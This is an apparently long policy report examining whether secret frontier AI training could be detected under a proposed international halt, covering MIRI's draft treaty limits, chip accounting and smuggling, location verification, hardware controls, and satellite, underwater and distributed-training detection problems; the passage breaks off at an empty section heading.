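# Could Secret Frontier AI Development Be Detected in Time to Enforce an International Halt?

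## What a halt would forbid, and why detection is disputed

An international halt on frontier AI development is a proposed agreement under which states would ban training AI systems above set limits, as well as research that would advance such systems. Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose models. No such agreement is in force. Advocates want a halt mainly because they fear superintelligence, AI that far outdoes people at every kind of mental work, and doubt that anyone yet knows how to control it.

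A single secret project could defeat a halt. If a state, or a group it shelters, secretly kept developing AI and reached superintelligence, the other parties' restraint would have achieved only a delay. They would therefore need to find the project early enough to stop it. Researchers disagree about whether they could, and most of the disagreement concerns computer chips.

### Why chips

A modern language model consists of hundreds of billions, sometimes trillions, of adjustable numbers. To train it, developers run huge quantities of data through the model and adjust the numbers slightly after each batch, and each adjustment takes arithmetic. Engineers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the training of that year's most powerful systems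 at about 10²⁵ FLOP.

The Nvidia H100, a chip designed for this work, performs about 990 trillion operations a second, and researchers use that amount of computing power as a unit, the H100-equivalent. At half its rated speed, one H100 would take about 640 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, while ten thousand would take a little over three weeks. By early 2025, frontier projects were approaching hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

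In 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and many co-authors, several of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, argued that this need for chips gives governments a way to control AI development. Training also needs data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those, whereas chips are physical objects that take up room, draw power and give off heat. Very few companies can make the advanced ones, and those companies depend on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Inspectors can also count chips and work out how much training their owner could do. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues also rank computing hardware as the easiest input to govern, but they caution that the best consumer graphics cards come close to AI chips in performance.

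### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, has written out what a halt might look like in law. Its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty with commentary in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition under the leadership of the United States and China, which other states would join for the benefits or, if need be, under sanctions. The two powers would form an executive council, and each would hold a veto. Training would fall under these limits:

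- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need neither report nor ask.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they must hand over their code and data in advance, use only methods from an approved list, and get written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on the spot.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Further training of an existing model is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues would limit chips as well as operations. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility, meaning one that its state had reported and opened to monitoring. States would have 120 days to find and gather such clusters. They would also have to update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

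The number 16 follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half speed, in a low-precision number format that doubles the chip's rated speed, would reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. A hobbyist with unregistered hardware could therefore reach the reporting threshold but could hardly reach the ban threshold. On the same assumptions, a thousand hidden H100s would pass the ban threshold in under twelve days.

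The ban also covers training runs smaller than some that developers had already completed when the draft came out. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Developers have released many of those for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them, so the draft sets a separate, lower limit on training them further. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody can predict what a model of a given size will be able to do. They call the numbers their best guesses.

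Limits on computing would not work for long by themselves, because better algorithms have cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty starts would take little more than 10²² four years later, which is roughly the level at which reporting becomes mandatory. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose models more capable or undermine the monitoring, but exempts narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, and would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to keep track of them.

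### Declared and undeclared chips

Verification means checking that parties keep their promises. Baker and colleagues break it into four subgoals. Three concern chips that states have declared: whether the owners describe their use truthfully, whether that use is legal, and whether any of it has gone unreported. The fourth is to establish that no undeclared clusters exist. A cheater needs to evade only one of these checks and will pick the easiest, so a regime catches violations about as well as its weakest check does.

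Inspectors know where to find declared chips, so they can count the machines, film them, tap the cables between them and compare the traffic with what the owner reports. They could also use location verification, which checks where a chip is by timing its signed replies to servers at known places. Much of the equipment does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect most of the methods they list to need years of research, but add that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. As a last resort, inspectors can confirm that the machines are off.

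If a party does not declare its chips, the others have to look for them from outside. They can use national technical means (a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing), informers, and gaps in the sales records. A challenge inspection, in which one party demands entry to a suspect site, declared or not, helps only once someone has a site to suspect. Under Article III of the MIRI draft, the executive council must also approve such inspections by consensus, so it appears that either leading power could block one on its own territory.

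Hidden chips also do not need to be in one place. Distributed training uses many separate sites, joined by ordinary network links, to train one model. Scher and Thiergart give this as a reason to track chips through the supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centres.

Checking declared chips is a hard engineering problem, but money, time and access can make it easier. The dispute over whether a halt is enforceable is mainly about undeclared chips.

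### Who thinks detection workable

Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that governments lack the will. They estimate that a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are uncertain about sites with 1,000 chips and expect real difficulty below 100. They also concede that a state could sabotage its own round-up of chips, in which case other states could not rely on its declarations. They doubt that large secret state facilities existed in 2025, but think governments may build some once they see what is at stake, so delay makes the problem worse.

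Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's best-known figures, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Like the draft treaty, their remedy relies on putting advanced chips where monitors can watch them. PauseAI, a campaign group started in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty that stops the training of the most powerful systems. Its founder, Joep Meindertsma, co-wrote a 2025 proposal for a "pause button" that would work by tracking and controlling chips. Anyone with a reliable way to hide chips could evade all three plans.

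The research surveys attach more conditions:

- Wasil and colleagues find no single method foolproof. Remote methods can reveal large facilities but struggle against deliberate concealment, while inspections give firmer assurance and need the suspect state's consent.
- Scher and Thiergart judge verification of many agreements likely to be feasible, even at short notice, given strong political will and some cooperation from the countries under scrutiny.
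- Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually rely on six largely independent layers of checks, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes. Until much more research is done, they expect cheats to be able to get round the technical layers.
- Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today and verifiable after about five years of serious effort. They reach that verdict on purposely gloomy assumptions, among them that distributed training works well.

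These surveys share some authors. Aaron Scher of MIRI worked on two of them and on the draft treaty, his colleague Peter Barnett co-wrote Wasil's survey, and Miles Brundage contributed to both Baker's and Harack's. The surveys' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four separate teams would be.

Baker and colleagues also consider only runs that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s at half their rated speed perform nearly 8 × 10²⁴ operations in three months, about eight times the MIRI ban's threshold. A smaller covert run could therefore break the treaty and still fall below the scale they studied.

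### What laboratory leaders have said

The heads of the leading laboratories have talked about nuclear-style oversight for some years. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In 2023 OpenAI proposed an international authority with the power to inspect AI systems and require audits. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, made the comparison again at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying the world may need "something like an IAEA" for international coordination and especially for responding quickly to events (quoted in Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*).

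In July 2026, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan centred on testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three want independent tests and a US-led body but differ over the US government's role. Hassabis modelled his proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. By September the three companies were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.

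That same month Amodei and Altman agreed that AI development needs to slow down (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic appealed to the United Nations for regulation (Associated Press, via Slashdot, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

Support for a slowdown or for testing does not amount to support for the inspections a halt would need. A body that tests models before release examines the models companies submit, so it would not find an undeclared cluster.

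### The sceptics' case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that arms control on the verge of superintelligence would be unstable, because any party could break out too easily and would gain too much by doing so. His objection applies even if the other parties detect the breakout. Doubts about whether they could detect it draw heavily on work by people who favour verification.

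Some of those doubts come from history. States have hidden weapons programmes from treaty partners before, and inspectorates depend on the states they inspect. North Korea joined the IAEA in 1974, later left and has expelled its inspectors, according to a Quartz article on OpenAI's use of the nuclear model. By 2019 the agency was also struggling to keep up with inspections as budgets shrank and nuclear technology spread. Harack and colleagues acknowledge a pessimistic reading of the historical record, in which states have never accepted significant restraint on a strategically important military technology that had no substitute. They prefer a more balanced reading, but still call governing such technologies very difficult.

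Detection is also difficult because the hardware can take up little space. An enrichment plant needs halls of centrifuges and a supply of uranium, whereas sixteen H100s fit into two servers. Even a cluster large enough to break the proposed ban within weeks would be small compared with the commercial data centres visible in satellite images and grid records. Wasil and colleagues note that a state could also put its computing hardware underground or spread it over many small sites.

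It is also hard to prove an absence. A state can show that it has some AI capability by demonstrating it, but showing that it lacks one, or that no team anywhere on its territory is working on one, would take a great deal of evidence of many kinds. A careful cheat might supply much the same evidence as an honest state. Harack and colleagues see a partial solution in the finite stock of chips. The more chips inspectors can account for, the fewer remain for a covert project, as long as no state is making chips in secret.

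## How many chips a state could keep out of the count

Inspectors would account for AI chips by comparing the number made worldwide with the number they can find in declared facilities. The difference, minus scrapped chips, is the most that covert projects could be using. The number made is fairly easy to establish because so few companies make the parts. Finding the chips is much harder because owners have been installing, reselling and moving them for years with no international body to report to.

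### From the factory to the data centre

An advanced AI chip usually starts on an ASML machine that prints circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses those machines to make almost all of the most advanced processors. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit. Companies such as Supermicro and Dell then build the units into servers.

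*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could follow every new chip through these steps because so few plants are involved. If tracking failed, governments could halt production altogether. The paper considers a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today because such a plant is too large and complex.

Inspectors could also check the records of each production step against those of the next. Each H100 has five working stacks of memory. If the memory makers shipped five million stacks for H100s and the packaging plants reported only 900,000 finished chips, inspectors would have to find out whether the remaining half a million stacks were scrapped or went into unreported chips. To hide many new chips, a state would need false records from several companies in several countries.

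However, knowing a factory's output does not establish who its customers are. In 2025 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that TSMC had filled orders from front companies for more than two million AI processor dies that ended up with Huawei, a Chinese company barred from ordering them.

A count of extreme-ultraviolet machines would also miss the AI processors that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, makes for Huawei on older ASML machines. Koopmanschap and Barten propose stopping production at any plant that inspectors could not track. Under that rule, China would have to let inspectors into its chip factories or close them.

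### The chips already sold

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. Epoch AI has also tried to trace who owns the world's frontier chips, and linked 15.7 million of 20.2 million to specific companies, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They write of "chips", but their total is close enough to 22 million that the unit is probably H100-equivalents.

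That leaves 4.5 million, or 22%. About 1.1 million belong to unspecified owners in China, and the other 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Inspectors who know who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the stock to particular data centres, though it looked just for the largest ones and used only public sources. Inspectors with legal powers and access to sales records would locate a much larger share.

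They would need to, because even a small percentage of this stock is a large number of chips. One per cent of 22 million is 220,000 H100-equivalents, enough for more than 13,000 clusters of the size at which the MIRI draft would require registration. The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing power, according to the think tank IFP, so if American owners failed to declare 1% of theirs, China's count would be short by about 165,000 H100-equivalents.

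### Two estimates of what could stay hidden

Aaron Scher of MIRI guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape the count under his organisation's treaty. He assumes that governments take the danger seriously enough to accept intrusive checks. His range covers chips that owners hide before the treaty begins and gaming hardware that someone collects and adapts. He expects the hidden stock to shrink over time as chips wear out and inspectors find more of them, but says nobody knows the true figure.

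The other estimate comes from *Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. Its supplement on covert projects assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both countries are competent, China at diverting chips and the United States at enforcing the plan's policies. On those assumptions, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for later detection. The covert project in the scenario's branch that includes one has about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

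*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post presenting the scenario, estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. According to the post, most of these are in data centres too big to hide, and the governments would find the others through customer records from Nvidia and TSMC.

The two estimates are close as percentages of the world's chip stock, though they differ widely in the number of chips. Scher's range is about 0.05% to 2.3% of the stock at the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project gets a much larger number because its scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world by early 2029, roughly nine times as many as at the end of 2025. If the share that escapes the count stays the same, a state could hide more chips with each year of delay.

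Neither estimate is a measurement, and both come from people who want an agreement. American intelligence could also have strong suspicions that fall short of the standard of "unambiguous evidence."

### Smuggling to China as a test

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the smuggling that followed is the best available evidence of how well anyone can track these chips. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

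Its researchers approached the total from two directions:

- **Chips leaving legal channels.** They listed public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this for claims that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, then scaled it up for smuggling that nobody had noticed. They assumed that about 25% of diversion comes to light, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are 25% and 33%, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The median was 530,000.
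- **Chips on sale in China.** They multiplied the number of dealers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), then added a share for buyers who bypass dealers. The median was 700,000.

The final figure combines the two estimates, with more weight on the first. Their agreement is reassuring but loose, since each interval spans about a factor of ten. The detection rate is the biggest unknown on the export side, and the evidence does not show whether it is closer to 10% or 80%.

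The dealer figures follow earlier work at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) also collected individual cases, including the arrest of three people in Singapore over servers worth $390 million.

Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversion allegations. In the first, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a Californian server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, but it specifically places only $510 million worth there. The buyer was reportedly a Bangkok firm called OBON (Grunewald, 2026, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). The servers would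 have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred in total, so asking OBON where it planned to install them could have revealed the problem.

The second case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with close ties to China. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them but not the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If Nvidia's recount is right, the total from the listed allegations falls by nearly 40%. Epoch AI's model allows for this possibility.

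Later evidence suggests that the flow continued. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cites trade statistics in which China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Part of the gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers. But servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they were AI hardware. Nanos and colleagues estimate that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. At about a kilowatt each, that is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, close to the top of the range for the end of 2025.

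Chinese records also reveal some of the trade. AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) reports that a Reuters review found over $3 billion of Chinese computing projects built around restricted Nvidia processors. Researchers have also found traces of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Individual shipments are harder to identify. A report from C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that works from public records, identified 50 diverted shipments over three years, worth $13.4 million in total, or about half of one per cent of the value in the Supermicro case alone.

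### What the smuggling record implies for a halt

Sceptics can fairly say that tracking failed. Nvidia knew the customer, had the sales records and was facing questions from its own government, yet it lost track of more than a third of Megaspeed's chips for a time. The Commerce Department was also slow to respond, putting Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, about a year after the audit. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* recounts reports that the department had earlier paused its investigation after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted it.

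Supporters of a halt can answer that nobody had seriously tried to track the chips. Export controls included no international register of chips and no routine inspections. Sellers made money on each order, and selling restricted chips is legal inside China, whose government had no reason to help enforce the controls. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed, it found a shortfall. A rule requiring buyers to show where they will install their servers would probably have raised doubts about the OBON order.

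The supporters have the better argument about chips made after a halt begins, because inspectors could register each one at the factory and visit it afterwards. The smuggling record is more worrying for chips already sold, because a register of those starts from what owners declare, and the seller's records may place a smuggled chip in Malaysia or Thailand. The Chinese government could order its companies to hand over smuggled chips, many of which seem to be in ordinary commercial use, but if it wanted to cheat, it could leave them undeclared and say it had never known about them. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is already above the top of Scher's range for what would escape a treaty.

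### Timing a chip's replies

Location verification would help keep a register up to date between inspections. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 20 milliseconds, the signal took at most 10 milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within about 2,000 kilometres of the server. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away.

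Winding cables and busy routers add delay, which makes a chip look farther away than it is. Nothing can make it look nearer, because no signal travels faster than light. The delay to a server therefore sets the chip's maximum distance from it, which defines a circle around the server. With several servers, inspectors can narrow the chip's location to the area where the circles overlap.

The method suits export controls better than a halt. An exporter can often determine whether a chip has gone to China by locating it to within a circle hundreds of kilometres wide, but inspectors enforcing a halt need to know whether it is still in its declared building. Even a one-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 100 kilometres of the timing equipment, so inspectors would need that equipment at or very near the site.

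It also has gaps that faster replies would not close:

- If someone extracts a chip's secret key, another machine can sign on its behalf while the chip works elsewhere.
- A chip that is switched off or cut off from the network does not reply. It may have failed, or it may be in a covert cluster, and inspectors can tell only by asking to see it.
- Many older chips, and chips from makers outside the scheme, lack a suitable key or the software to use it.

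A missing reply is still useful. If 5,000 chips registered at one site stopped replying in the same month, inspectors would have good grounds for a visit.

### Checks built into the hardware

Other proposals would record or limit what chips do. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, suggested that chips should occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep the data and code, and inspectors would later read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and rerun parts of the training to see whether the results matched. Inspectors could then check what declared chips had done before the inspection. The scheme is still a research proposal. It needs secure logging on the chip, and inspectors would have to allow for small differences because repeated training runs do not always produce identical numbers.

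In a 2024 CNAS report, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed a security module on each chip that could confirm the chip's location or stop the chip from running without a valid licence. Many of the components already exist in commercial chips, but they would need hardening against an owner who can take the machine apart. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, studied two versions the same year. One, offline licensing, would stop a chip from working after a set amount of use unless it received a new licence. The other would restrict a chip's fast connections to a small fixed group of other chips, so its owner could not assemble a large cluster.

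Licensing would be the most effective of these ideas against chips that disappear. A chip stolen from a declared facility would stop working when its licence ran out, even if nobody found it.

A more ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which James Petrie and colleagues described in 2025. It would enclose the chip in a tamper-resistant case with a separate processor that checks the chip's work against agreed rules. Governments could update the rules without replacing the hardware. The design is at an early stage and would probably take years to develop and secure. Koopmanschap and Barten note that similar equipment outside the chip might cover chips with no built-in security, but call it an open question whether that would work in every case.

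Retrofitted equipment can cover only chips that inspectors have access to, and new designs can cover only chips that factories have not yet made. Neither would reduce a stock that a state had already hidden.

### Washington, Nvidia and Beijing

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some way of verifying where exported AI chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the draft's options as facility inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips themselves. A company's statement is much weaker evidence than a timed reply from a chip, so the bill's value for verification depends on which option regulators choose.

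In November 2026 the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval needed for three bills to join the package. The main one would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act may well be another. Neither house had passed the package by 4 December.

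Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers chips for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Its threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one. Rhodium Group estimates that the American lead over China in computing power in 2027 would grow from sixfold to twelvefold if Washington enforced controls on smuggling and renting and withdrew existing export licences for Nvidia's H200 chip. Licences record where chips are supposed to go, but someone still has to check that they stay there.

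Nvidia has resisted mandatory controls. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that kill switches and backdoors in chips would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in an interview that Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its replies, which supports Foster's account.

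Beijing has treated tracking as a security threat. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors. China later restricted imports of the H20 even though Washington had allowed sales to resume. If tracking pushes Chinese buyers towards domestic chips, American location checks will cover less of China's stock. Under a halt, both governments would have to trust the monitoring hardware, so each would probably insist on examining its design and sharing control of its keys.

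## Finding hidden computing sites

Chips missed by the count still have to run somewhere. A building full of them needs cooling equipment, workers to build and maintain it, and a large, steady supply of electricity. How much of this outsiders can detect depends mainly on the size of the site.

### Power, heat and cooling

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW). Its load hardly varies between day and night, unlike that of an office or a shop, so it can stand out in a utility's records. However, those records seldom show what the power is used for. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW.

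Cooling equipment is more revealing. Chillers and cooling towers usually stand outside the building or on its roof, where satellites can photograph them, and their size indicates how much heat they remove. Epoch AI combines these images with regulatory filings and data on chips to estimate a site's computing power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, for example, describes a data centre with the computing power of about 199,000 H100 chips, running on 237 MW.

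The satellite company SatVu says its thermal cameras can distinguish features 3.5 metres across by day or night, according to DataCentreNews UK. Aircraft can photograph a building from the side at centimetre resolution. Construction also leaves traces, such as permits, news reports and cleared land.

Finding a site is often harder than measuring it. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that some US data centres are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, even though nobody is trying to hide them from a treaty, and that many sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

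### What gives a site away at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the outward appearance of sites of three sizes, assuming no deliberate concealment:

- **10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 MW).** The computers fit into roughly 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is conspicuous.
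- **1,000 H100-equivalents (about 1 MW).** Air-cooled chillers are enough, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same equipment.
- **100 H100-equivalents (about 100 kilowatts).** Everything fits into a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

The best public test of satellite detection used a classifier that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built in 2025 to recognise data centres. The classifier found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller sites, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test gives little indication of where in that range detection starts to fail.

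Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites the sample contained, or how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres. Even if it wrongly flagged only one building in a thousand, a nationwide search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads. They acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

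### Deliberate concealment

Besides putting a site underground, a state could disguise it as a factory or give it its own power supply. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively concealed its sites, nobody could rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They also say researchers have studied concealment too little to be confident about this range. Even a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the MIRI draft's ban threshold within days.

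Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up the fans and compressors of an underground site, but only from nearby. They can help confirm a suspicion but are of little use for searching a country.

As chips become more efficient, large computing sites will use less power and so look smaller. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents of the newest chips would need only about 1 MW after five years and could pass for a hotel. A halt would slow this trend for covert projects if inspectors registered new chips at the factory, because those projects would then have to rely mostly on older, less efficient chips.

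### Data centres under the sea

Some researchers have worried that a state could hide its chips on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examined this for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. It found that seawater could cool such a cluster and that existing types of cable could deliver the 150 to 200 MW it would need.

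Repairs are the main obstacle to running a large AI cluster underwater. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, 419 unexpected interruptions occurred in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Technicians on land fix many such faults by replugging a cable or cleaning a connector. An underwater operator would need a lot of spare equipment or frequent visits. Existing underwater projects are also far smaller than such a cluster. Microsoft's second trial, which ended in 2020, drew 240 kilowatts, and the only company running underwater data centres commercially is Highlander, in China.

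A cluster operating underwater would be hard to detect. In most open coastal water, currents would disperse its heat before it warmed the surface noticeably. Underwater microphones could probably pick up the hum of its transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but microphones that close would usually be inside the state's territorial waters, and ships and wind farms hum at similar frequencies.

Construction and servicing would be easier to notice. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the power cables such a cluster would need. Satellites can follow those ships and watch the few shipyards able to build the hulls, though a cable laid before the halt might not arouse suspicion. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheater would more likely choose a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building.

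### Splitting the work among many sites

A covert project could avoid large sites by distributing training across many smaller ones, but those sites would have to exchange a lot of data. In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different batches of data, and each group calculates its own adjustments to the model. The groups must combine these adjustments before continuing. For a model with 405 billion adjustable numbers, one full set of adjustments takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A fast data-centre link, at 400 gigabits per second, can carry that in 16 seconds, while a broadband line at 100 megabits per second would take 18 hours.

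Newer methods reduce the traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before sending the others a compressed version of the changes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) reports that the sites that trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet in 2024 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them wastes some of the work, and the waste grows with the number of sites. In the simplest versions, each site must also hold the whole model in memory, which limits the model's size.

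Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated these losses for MIRI. In the simulation, a developer cheats by keeping every site below the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. It connects the sites by ordinary broadband and trains for up to two years. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ban threshold, would need less than $2 million of hardware. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about $31 million of hardware across 34 sites, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need $3.8 billion of hardware across nearly 5,000 sites.

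The largest run would use computing power inefficiently. Its many small sites could hold only a small model, which would train on far more data than it could use well. Rahman estimates that a single data centre could produce an equally good model with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth as much. Developers often accept some of this inefficiency because small models are cheaper to run, so the estimate may overstate the loss in milder cases.

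The simulation also goes far beyond what anyone has tried. The largest real run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the MIRI threshold. Rahman's formulas come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and the simulation applies them to up to 250 times as many. Covenant-72B did better than an early version of the simulator assumed, mainly because it compressed its updates much further. But Rahman also assumes that the cheater has enough fresh data and that every site sends its updates on time.

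Other researchers disagree about how far distributed training can scale. Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov of Epoch AI judged in 2025 that a developer could train one model across 23 large data centres, but assumed 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable and 10,000 MW of power, which would hardly suit a covert project. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls it unclear how well training over slow links can keep up with the frontier, but warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. It also cites a stronger objection from Mueller, a researcher who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, so controlling it would require unrealistic control over computing in general.

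### MIRI's memory limit

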